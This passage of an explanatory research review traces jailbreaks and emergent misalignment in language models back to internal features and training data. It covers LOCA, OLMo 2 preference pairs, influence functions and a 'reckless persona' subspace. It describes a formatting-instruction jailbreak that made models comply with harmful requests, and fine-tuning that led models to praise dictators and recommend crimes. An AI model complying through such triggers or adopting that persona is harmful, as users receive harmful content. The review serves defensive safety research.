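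The two searches gave more similar results for where the jailbreak acted than for what it did. Both changed the marker for the assistant's turn and the same punctuation mark. Across the wider set of Llama jailbreaks, LOCA mostly changed tokens within the prompt in early layers, then changed more punctuation and final formatting tokens in middle layers. This fits the earlier evidence that the tokens just before the answer carry much of the refusal signal.

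The two explanations could still be compatible if the early changes lead to the later ones. A simple test would be to make the five changes in layer 3 and check whether the two features in layer 11 return to their values from the refused run. Kumar and Ahuja don't report running this test.

### What a small set proves

If the model complied before six changes and refuses after them, this counterfactual test shows that the changes together restored refusal in that run. The older methods' failures also make it unlikely that an arbitrary set of 20 changes would have worked. But the search can't show that the set is minimal, because LOCA picks the best single change at each step and never compares whole sets.

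Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's refusal score is −6 and the model refuses when the score is above zero. Changes A, B and C raise the score by 3, 2 and 2. Changes D and E do nothing separately but raise it by 7 together. LOCA would choose A, B and C and report three changes, although D and E together would have been enough. The two sets share no changes, so an investigator who saw only one would not know the other existed.

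Some of the chosen changes may also be unnecessary, because a later change can make an earlier one redundant. Undoing each change in turn would reveal this, and would take only six more runs for a set of six. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* describes a search in the opposite direction, for features whose removal makes a model comply with a harmful request. The search prunes its first list of features, then looks for interactions between features in a separate stage. A similar stage might help LOCA find pairs like D and E.

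A restored refusal also doesn't mean that the changes undid what the jailbreak did. Lee, Breck and Arditi asked Gemma-2-2B a harmless question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and it answered. When they strengthened a feature for infectious disease, the model refused and warned of a dangerous pathogen. There was no jailbreak to undo, so strengthening the feature can cause a refusal on its own.

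LOCA has some protection against this, because it can only move a feature towards its value in the refused run. But that depends on comparing the right tokens, and Kumar and Ahuja found that LOCA worked about as well when they matched the tokens of the two prompts at random. They call this counterintuitive and guess that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry similar safety information, so copying from any of them works. If so, some of LOCA's changes may add a general warning rather than repair the specific thing the jailbreak disrupted.

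Zhao, Huang and colleagues have a test that could help show whether LOCA's changes restore a model's recognition of harm or only its refusal. They asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made the models answer "Certainly" about harmless requests, whereas pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". An investigator could ask the same question about a jailbroken request before and after LOCA's changes. If the answer went from "No" to "Certainly", the changes would have restored the model's recognition of the harm. If the model refused the request but still answered "No", the changes would have acted at a later step. Adding the question would alter the prompt, though, so the changes might not carry over exactly.

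Finally, the size of the set depends on which features the autoencoder provides. If one autoencoder has a single feature for requests about illegal weapons and another splits it into five, the same repair could take one change or five. It is therefore risky to conclude that jailbreaks of Llama are simpler because they average 6–8 changes and those of Gemma-2 average 12. Llama's features came from an autoencoder trained partly on chats and misaligned text, while Gemma-2's came from one trained on the base model with ordinary documents. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama's explanations much easier to interpret, which they attribute to the difference in training text.

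The labels are also a problem because they describe the texts on which a feature is active, while LOCA changes how far an activation extends along the feature's direction. That distance can differ between two runs even if the feature is active in neither, which may be why labels about chemical companies and newsletters appear in an explanation of a request about firearms. Kumar and Ahuja accept that an autoencoder's directions may not be the best ones for explaining jailbreaks, and hope that curved shapes in the activations will be easier to interpret than straight lines.

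## Preference data: harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Patching and LOCA work on a finished model, so finding out why it learned to fail requires the training data. The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) published the data for its OLMo 2 models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used these to trace a jailbreak to particular preference pairs, then changed the pairs and retrained the model to test whether they caused it.

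The jailbreak adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, to a harmful request. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 refused harmful requests with or without the instruction. After direct preference optimization (DPO), it still refused the requests on their own but sometimes complied when they included the instruction.

### What DPO learns from a pair

The DPO loss given earlier compared a refusal with a harmful answer, but it works the same way for any pair of accepted and rejected answers. The loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m measures how much further the model has moved towards the accepted answer than towards the rejected one since DPO began. The margin is the difference between the changes in their log-probabilities, multiplied by β. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. As an invented example, suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the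 accepted answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. The margin is then 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The slope of the loss also shrinks, from 0.5 to 0.27, so a pair has less effect once the model ranks its answers correctly.

The DPO formula does not depend on what the answers contain. If the accepted answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, DPO will train the model to comply just as readily as it would train it to refuse if the labels were swapped.

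To build OLMo 2's preference data, AllenAI sampled answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. It then made 378,341 pairs by accepting the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and choosing the rejected one at random from the rest. When the accepted answer complies and the rejected one refuses, GPT-4o must have scored the compliant answer at least as high as every other answer to that prompt, so the preference for compliance isn't an accident of the random draw.

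### How often the model complied

Xiao and Aranguri tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, all from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations. They sampled 100 answers to each. The version before DPO almost never gave a harmful answer, and the version after DPO did so 7.63% of the time. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate was 25%. An average can hide large differences between prompts. In an example from a companion write-up, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the smaller model complied with one request 95% of the time with the instruction and never without it. (Goodfire is the company where Aranguri works.)

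The published examples are fairly mild, such as insults and a false rumour about a business competitor. But users often add word limits without meaning to get around a refusal. Safety tests usually contain harmful requests without word limits, which may be why the problem went unnoticed.

The judge was GPT-5-mini, and a human annotator agreed with it on 90.6% of 500 answers. It had flagged half of those answers as harmful, but in the experiment it flagged fewer than one in ten, so its errors could matter a lot. Xiao and Aranguri don't report how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were misses. If they were evenly split, the true rate of harmful answers would be about 16%. At the same error rates, one of the repairs described below, which appeared to lower the rate to 1.7%, would have lowered it only to about 11%. If nearly all the errors were false alarms, the reported improvement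 would be about right.

### Finding a behaviour nobody had named

According to the paper, the behaviour was found by an unsupervised search, meaning that nobody has to specify what to look for. The search takes random user prompts and random training pairs and measures, for every combination, how closely the change in the model's answer to the prompt resembles the difference between the two answers in the pair. A clustering algorithm then puts similar prompts and similar pairs next to each other in a large table, and a person reads the clusters.

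The clusters corresponded to real changes. After DPO, the model used about six times as much bold text and gave longer replies to short greetings. Another cluster contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards.

But Goodfire reports that the researchers first noticed the formatting problem because the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M shared a very specific format. The harmful cluster mixed these prompts with ordinary harmful requests, and Goodfire does not claim that clustering alone would have found the behaviour again. So the search is good evidence that DPO had made the model more compliant with harmful requests, but a person had to spot what triggered this particular failure.

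A test on OLMo 3, the next generation, provides better support for the search. There, the search found a cluster of harmful role-play prompts. When Xiao and Aranguri ran each of these prompts 50 times, the rate of harmful answers rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it. They didn't retrain OLMo 3 to find out which preference pairs were responsible.

### Scoring each training pair

To trace the formatting failure, Xiao and Aranguri needed a score for every pair. They had the model from before DPO read two answers to the same prompt, and averaged its activations over the tokens of each answer:

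v(behaviour) = ā(answer after DPO) − ā(answer before DPO)

v(pair) = ā(accepted answer) − ā(rejected answer)

Here ā is the average activation in one layer. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

score = v(behaviour) · v(pair) / ( ‖v(behaviour)‖ ‖v(pair)‖ )

A pair that teaches compliance gets a high score. For example, if the behaviour vector were (3, 4) and the pair's vector were (4, 3), the score would be 24/25, or 0.96. Switching the pair's accepted and rejected answers would change the score to −0.96.

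A single prompt would give a noisy behaviour vector, so they averaged the vectors from 150 prompts. They had a version of Grok write 8,000 harmful requests, then kept those for which the judge found toxicity only when the model had been through DPO and the request came with a formatting instruction. The averaged vector, taken at layer 20, is the "probe" in the paper's title. It is more like the refusal direction than the trained classifiers usually called probes.

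Adding this vector to the activations of the pre-DPO model raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, but had little effect on requests without one. Xiao and Aranguri conclude that the vector captures this specific behaviour rather than harmfulness in general. The vector could also make the model more compliant overall, if the formatting instruction had already brought the model closer to answering.

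Goodfire summarizes the five highest-scoring pairs. Four contain requests for comic material with crude or sexually explicit descriptions, and the fifth contains a request for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In each pair, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri call such pairs mislabelled, though people would disagree about some of them, particularly the poem.

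### Changing the data and retraining

A high score shows only that a pair resembles the behaviour. To test whether the highest-scoring pairs caused it, Xiao and Aranguri removed them and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. In other runs, they kept the pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected answers. They did the same with random pairs as a control and with pairs chosen by two other methods.

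One of these was LESS, a method related to influence functions that takes less compute. It compares the change in the model's weights from training on a pair with the change from training on examples of the harmful behaviour. The other had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of both answers and ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining. With the original data, it was 7.63%.

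| Pairs chosen by | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs chosen by the probing vector, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful compliance by 63%, and switching them cut it by 78%. Removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference. This is strong evidence that the chosen pairs include causes of the failure, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in training and had a proper control. The test prompts also came from real users, whereas Grok had written the prompts used to build the probing vector.

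The evidence that the probing vector is the best method is weaker. It came last of the three methods when Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 pairs, and switching the 12,000 pairs it ranked highest helped less than switching 12,000 random pairs. They suggest that switching works only above a certain number of pairs, but that doesn't explain why the random switches did better. They also suggest that gradient methods such as LESS become noisy when used to pick many pairs. LESS did get worse when used to remove 30,000 pairs, but not when used to switch 30,000.

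Some of this may be variation between training runs. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so a gap of one percentage point between two methods may not reflect a real difference. The paper's margins of error don't cover that variation, and they also look too narrow. The margin on the 7.63% figure is ±0.36 points, but 12,000 answers would give nearly ±0.5 even if every prompt were equally likely to produce a harmful answer.

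Switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate by about a third, so finding the right pairs doesn't account for all of the 78% reduction. The side effects also seem to come from switching pairs in general. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 72.5% to 68.2% with the probing vector's pairs and to 68.5% with random ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.8% to 11.2% with the probing vector's pairs and to 10.8% with random ones. Removing pairs had no clear effect on maths accuracy and only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

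Xiao and Aranguri traced a cause of this failure, and the repair also worked with more varied formatting instructions, though they tested this on only ten prompts. They report no tests of the retrained models on other kinds of jailbreak, such as persona prompts or encoded requests, so it isn't clear whether the same pairs weakened the model's refusals more widely.

### What the search cost

Scoring all 378,341 pairs with the probing vector took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the toxicity ratings cost $500. These figures are the basis for the claim that the method is over ten times cheaper than the alternatives "once trained".

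To find the 150 prompts, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, both with and without an instruction, from each of two checkpoints. That gave GPT-5-mini 3.2 million answers to rate, compared with about 757,000 for rating both answers in every training pair. At the same price per answer, building the probing vector would have cost around $2,100. LESS used the same 150 prompts and would share that cost, but the toxicity ratings need no examples of the behaviour. They may well be the cheapest option for someone tracing a single failure, and they did better at the smallest scale.

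*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a smaller retraining test of LESS. In one of the benchmark's settings, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest improved safety more than removing those picked by baseline methods. Goodfire points out that such benchmarks use deliberately poisoned data. The OLMo 2 failure is a more realistic test because nobody planted it, but that also means the rankings can't be checked against a known list of the pairs that caused it.

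### Which models wrote the answers

Investigators can also trace the pairs back to the 20 models that wrote the answers. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's accepted answers appeared in the top 3,000 pairs, and the average was about 0.8%. Under the probing vector, InternLM-2.5-20B had the highest share, at 1.87%, followed by a smaller InternLM model and two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Removing every pair that any of these four had contributed to lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.33%. A variant of the method, which scored each pair by its best match among the 150 separate vectors, put GPT-4o in the group in place of one of the Gemma models. Removing that group's pairs lowered the rate to 1.17%.

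These are some of the best results in the study, but they don't show that the removed models caused the harmful compliance. Each ranking method picked a different set of four, and removing any of these sets lowered the rate to 3.28% or less. Each removal also cut a lot of training data. The four models chosen by the probing vector had supplied 26% of all accepted answers, and removing them also removed the pairs in which they had supplied the rejected answer. Xiao and Aranguri report no run that removed four models at random, so some of the improvement may come from doing less preference training.

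### Why the grader preferred compliance

A compliant answer could do damage only after GPT-4o gave it the top score. The study doesn't examine why GPT-4o scored such answers highest. Xiao and Aranguri describe the grading in one sentence and don't regrade the pairs.

One possible reason is that the rubric rewarded answers for following instructions. Many of the top-ranked prompts contain detailed requirements for tone and format, and a refusal satisfies none of them. If so, this would also help explain why a formatting instruction became the trigger, because DPO would have taught the model to answer harmful requests that contain detailed instructions. Researchers could test this by removing only the compliance-favouring pairs whose prompts contain such instructions, then comparing the result with removing the same number of compliance-favouring pairs whose prompts don't. The researchers found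 that ranking pairs by toxicity and instruction-following together worked no better than ranking them by toxicity alone, but this result concerns which pairs to remove, not what GPT-4o was rewarding.

Another possibility is that GPT-4o was inconsistent on borderline requests. In one of the five pairs with the lowest scores, it preferred a response that refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, which is stranger than preferring a rude poem to a refusal. Taking the highest-scoring answer increases the effect of such inconsistency, because a single score that is too high can put a compliant answer ahead of several refusals.

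Someone with all the original answers could regrade them under a rubric that explicitly favours refusing harmful requests, rebuild the pairs and retrain the model. If the failure disappeared, the original rubric would be an earlier cause than the pairs. An investigator might then ask why AllenAI used a single automatic grader for both helpfulness and safety. No attribution method can answer that question, because it is about how people designed the process.

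Even without that last step, the case weakens the forum post's argument that jailbreaks in general are evidence of inner misalignment. That argument assumes that no annotator marked harmful compliance as good, and so that the training signal was correct. In OLMo 2, the signal was sometimes wrong. But the post covered only unquestionably harmful requests, and the top-ranked pairs are mostly milder, so its assumption may still hold for the worst cases.

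### From training examples to features

The OLMo 2 study connects data to behaviour but shows little about what changed inside the model. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to connect training data to internal changes in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fitted a simple formula that predicts refusal from 75 sparse-autoencoder features, then calculated how training on one more example would change the formula.

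The weights of the formula come from ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship while keeping the weights small:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X records how active each feature is on several thousand test prompts, Y is the log-probability that the model opens with a standard refusal phrase, and λ controls how strongly the method shrinks the weights, W. Habibi and colleagues took one training step on an example, measured the changes in X and Y, and used them to calculate the change in the weights, ΔW. An example can therefore act by changing how the model represents a request, or by changing how readily the model refuses a request it represents much as before. The example's overall score is ⟨ΔW, W⟩, which is positive if the example reinforces the existing weights, whether or not those weights are sensible.

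They applied this to 200 examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless ones. One feature responds to generalizations about religious and ethnic groups. Both halves changed its activity by similar amounts, but the refusals did more to raise the probability of refusing. Single examples also had side effects. Training on a refusal to write a violent story strengthened the link between this feature and refusal, even though the story had nothing to do with religion or ethnicity.

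The formula fits the model poorly, which limits what it can reveal about the model. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. It did better against guessing on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% compared with 50%. The feature with the largest positive weight in most versions of the formula is actually less active on prompts that the model refuses, which Habibi and colleagues attribute to the regression compensating for other features.

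They also used the scores to clean up the 200 examples, and had a language model judge the results on 200 prompts:

| Training | Correct decisions to refuse or comply, % | Harmful requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.0 | 74 |
| All 200 examples | 79.5 | 97 |
| Examples removed by an automatic rule | 80.0 | 96 |
| Examples removed after human review | 84.0 | 96 |

The model trained on the human-reviewed set scored 4.5 points, or nine prompts, higher than the model trained on the full set, mainly because it refused fewer harmless requests. Using the automatic rule instead gained one prompt. Habibi and colleagues didn't remove random examples for comparison, and they acknowledge that the gain could come from the training set's smaller size or different balance.

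The method also addresses a different question from the OLMo 2 study. The 200 examples were additional training data for a finished model, not the data Llama originally learned from when it was trained to refuse. They show how further training might change refusal, but not why the model already complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests.

### Looking for text that resembles known harm

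Both studies need activations from examples of the behaviour, but an average over a whole answer includes many words unrelated to the harm. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* addresses this problem by reducing the contribution of neutral material, such as common words and harmless facts, before searching for training examples whose activations or gradients are similar to those of a small set of known unsafe examples. The paper reports that this substantially improves how well attribution methods detect jailbreaks and gender-biased text, and that it outperforms existing filters, most of which are moderation classifiers.

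Xiao and Aranguri's vectors are less affected by this noise because they are computed by subtracting one answer to a prompt from another, which should cancel much of what the answers share. Denoising would probably matter more for ordinary fine-tuning data, which has no second answer to subtract.

This kind of filter requires only samples of the failure, not an explanation of it. It would find training text that looks like a jailbreak, but would probably miss harmless-looking data with harmful effects, such as the maths and code training that led Yong and Bach's models to reason their way out of refusing.

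All three methods need the training data, and checking their results also requires a checkpoint from before the suspect training. Xiao and Aranguri say that OLMo is the only recent, competitive open model family for which outsiders have both. Even with OLMo, a full check means repeating DPO for every change to the data, so they traced only one of the behaviours they found.

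## Fine-tuning data: emergent misalignment and influence functions

Xiao and Aranguri had to search hundreds of thousands of preference pairs for the source of an unplanned failure in OLMo 2. Attribution methods are easier to test when investigators already know which dataset is responsible, as they do in emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't explain it. The rate of misaligned answers also depends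 on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak because the model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, without a jailbreak prompt. But because a few thousand known examples caused the change, investigators can ask which of them mattered most and check the answer by retraining.

### Estimating the effect of one example

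The direct approach would be to retrain the model once without each example, which would take 6,000 training runs for a dataset of 6,000. An influence function estimates the results from a single trained model. The derivation given by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, starts from a model whose weights θ minimize the average loss over N training examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ)

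Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum, the slope is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the weights gives

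dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

An investigator usually cares about some output rather than the weights. If f is the loss on that output, which is low when the model is likely to produce it, the chain rule gives

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last gradient shows which way the training example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the training loss is flat. The first gradient shows how that change affects the output. If the result is negative, extra weight on the example makes the output more likely. Setting ε to −1/N cancels the example's share of the average training loss, so removing the example should change f by about −1/N times its influence.

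Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 9 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient on the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5 and H is 1, so dθ/dε is 5. Removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3, which gives an estimated θ of about 2.33. Refitting on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

The error arises because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the 9. Without the 9, only two-thirds of that curvature remains, so the same push of 1.67 moves θ by 2.5. For a mean, the estimated effect of removing one of N examples is (N − 1)/N of the true change, so the error is negligible when N is 6,000. If an investigator removes 20% of the data at once, the estimate is only four-fifths of the true change. Neural networks have no such simple correction, because their gradients and curvature both change as the weights move.

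The estimate for an output can be worse. Let f be the loss on the value 2, which is ½(4 − 2)² = 2 before the removal. Its gradient is 2, so the influence of the 9 is −2 × 1 × (−5) = 10, and the predicted change in f from removing the 9 is −10/3, or about −3.33. That would make the loss −1.33, but a squared error can't be negative, and the true loss after removal is 0.125. The formula still gets the direction right, and a ranking of examples can be useful even if the predicted sizes are wrong.

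Large models require further approximations because the Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries. EK-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and assumes that the statistics of a layer's inputs can be estimated separately from those of the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a table of about 280 trillion entries with two tables of about 17 million each. EK-FAC then uses real gradients to correct its estimate of the curvature along each direction. A cruder method ignores the Hessian and measures only how similar the directions of two gradients are. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers often fine-tune for a single pass through the data.

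### Which bad advice matters most

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested these estimates on three datasets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples at a time, then sampled ten answers to each of 44 general questions. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, scored each answer from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned.

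For the output part of the formula, they weighted each answer by its score minus the average score for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore had weights of opposite sign, and features common to both, such as being in English, mostly cancelled out. They then removed examples according to their influence and retrained the model with 12 random seeds in each condition.

The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence into ten equal groups and trained on each group separately. The most influential group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random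 tenth of the data, and the least influential group about 20 points less. The rate rose with influence across most of the groups in between, so the scores are also informative about examples that aren't at the extremes.

This is good evidence that the ranking reflects real effects of the training data, but the ranking is a poor guide to repairing the model. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left about 40% of answers misaligned, because the remaining examples were enough to cause the failure. This is similar to a jailbreak with two suspicious phrases, either of which would work without the other. Some examples have more influence than others, but the whole dataset is a better candidate for the root cause than any small part of it.

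WildGuard, a safety classifier, was less useful for ranking the career advice. Removing the examples it considered most harmful made no significant difference to misalignment. Paulo and colleagues also mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing EK-FAC's highest-ranked examples, some of which were good advice, reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's, so being better at recognizing harmful text did not make WildGuard better at predicting what the model would learn from it.

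The most influential examples often give absurd advice. One tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random, and another suggests explaining a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential ones are often just unhelpful, such as one that recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one. But the researchers found no property that explained the ranking. A language model rated the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

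Part of the explanation may be that some examples teach the narrow task better than others. A model trained on only the least influential 20% of examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. Learning the narrow task less well could then lead to weaker misalignment elsewhere.

The ranking also depends on the model, so a developer can't assume that the worst examples for one model are also the worst for another. Paulo and colleagues repeated the work with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, all of which became misaligned. On the car advice, most pairs of models had rankings that correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and on the other two datasets some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only a small part of the disagreement.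 Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than using OLMo's own. Being from the same family didn't reliably help.

### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

An influence function for a single answer may pick training examples that share its wording rather than its harmful character. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a concept, represented by a direction v in the model's activations. The direction can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a contrast between two personas. (Paulo and Jaburi worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent.) If a(x) is the model's activation on a test prompt x, the method asks how an example would change the activation along v:

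influence of z on v = −∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would reverse the ranking. Leaving out the Hessian and some other terms gives two methods that need less compute. Projection Difference compares the training answer's activations with those of the answer the model would have given anyway. Vector Filter uses only the training answer, so it can give a high score to an example that would teach the model nothing new. Projection Difference resembles the probe-based attribution used on OLMo 2, which also compared pairs of answers.

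| Method | What it scores | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Predicted effect on a chosen answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Predicted effect on the concept | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | How far the training answer differs from the model's own, along v | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | How far the training answer lies along v | 57 seconds |

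The paper's headline speed-up of 20 times therefore applies to Vector Filter, while Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function. The times for both slow methods also exclude calculating the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, looking for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They used four datasets containing misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in maths problems. Half of each dataset was benign. They ranked the examples with each method, retrained the models without the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and had a language model score the answers for the trait.

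Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets and traits. The methods that need less compute were competitive when the training data resembled the behaviour under test, as misaligned opinions resemble "evil" answers. They were less reliable on the maths mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all.

A small share of the data could again cause most of the harm. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score near 1 on a scale of 0 to 100, but training on a selected subset gave a score about ten times higher. A developer who tested only the model trained on the full dataset might have concluded that the data was almost harmless.

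The researchers also grouped training examples by the autoencoder features they activated. For one answer about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highest. The answer mentioned identity checks and free speech, so the method seems to have picked out examples related to incidental details. Concept Influence ranked groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime higher. This is a single example, but removing whole groups and retraining the model also worked better with Concept Influence.

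The next experiment used OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. Matching the instruction score with so little data is impressive, but the evil score was only 1.5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and the reported tests do not include jailbreaks.

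Concept Influence requires the investigator to name the concept in advance. That is easy when the model has become openly malicious, but someone investigating an unexplained failure may not know whether to look for malice, carelessness, gullibility or a habit of following formatting instructions.

### A persona that was already there

Knowing which examples matter doesn't explain why bad career advice should affect answers about world government. Nadaf tested the idea that the model treats the training data as evidence about whoever wrote it. On this account, someone who confidently gives reckless advice on one subject is probably reckless on others, so the model starts writing as that kind of person.

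The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same text under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences in four subject areas and found that they largely shared a small set of directions, or subspace. Most of this subspace lay outside the subspaces found in the same way for writing style and topic.

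Fine-tuning on narrow bad data made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of equal strength produced none. The random controls make this strong evidence that the persona subspace affects misalignment in this model.

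But the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A measure of how well the model had learned it fell from 0.902 to 0. The removal may have stopped the model from representing any bad character, in which case it would prevent much more than emergent misalignment. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about 36% of the misalignment, so the persona seems to matter more for forming the misalignment than for expressing it later. Attempts to edit the persona out of the finished weights failed.

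The evidence also comes from one model, and the original effect was difficult to reproduce in it. In Nadaf's runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the same code framed as educational. That framing should have lowered the rate. Intent did have a small effect in the first gradient step, but it didn't carry over to the judged answers.

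If the persona account is right, the bad advice triggers something the model learned earlier, so the search for a root cause has to include training that came before fine-tuning. Nadaf can't say how far back to look, because the model had already been through pretraining and alignment training, and either could have produced the persona. The account might also explain the influence rankings, since absurd advice given with confidence is stronger evidence of a reckless author than a poorly chosen course is. Researchers could test this by measuring whether the most influential examples in the bad-advice datasets push activations furthest towards the persona.

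The reckless persona partly overlaps with the assistant direction that Lu and colleagues linked to persona jailbreaks, but Nadaf still got a misalignment rate of 0.0% after excluding the overlap. Prompts and fine-tuning may both bring out characters the model learned earlier, through partly different mechanisms.

### Rewriting the influential examples

Luo and colleagues compared three ways to use an influence ranking: deleting examples, giving them double weight, and rewriting their answers while leaving the questions unchanged. They mainly tested abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned each of four models, ranging from 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 ordinary examples. They applied each intervention to 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, chosen from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, or at random.

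Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, and sometimes changed abstention in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting examples as abstentions worked much better. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 originally declined 46.9% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting random examples raised this to 50.2%, rewriting the top-ranked examples raised it to 59.7%, and rewriting the bottom-ranked examples raised it to 63.3%.

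They repeated the experiment for safety refusals in the same model. The table gives safety scores on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks. The unmodified model scored 0.792.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Predicted to support refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Give double weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
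| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

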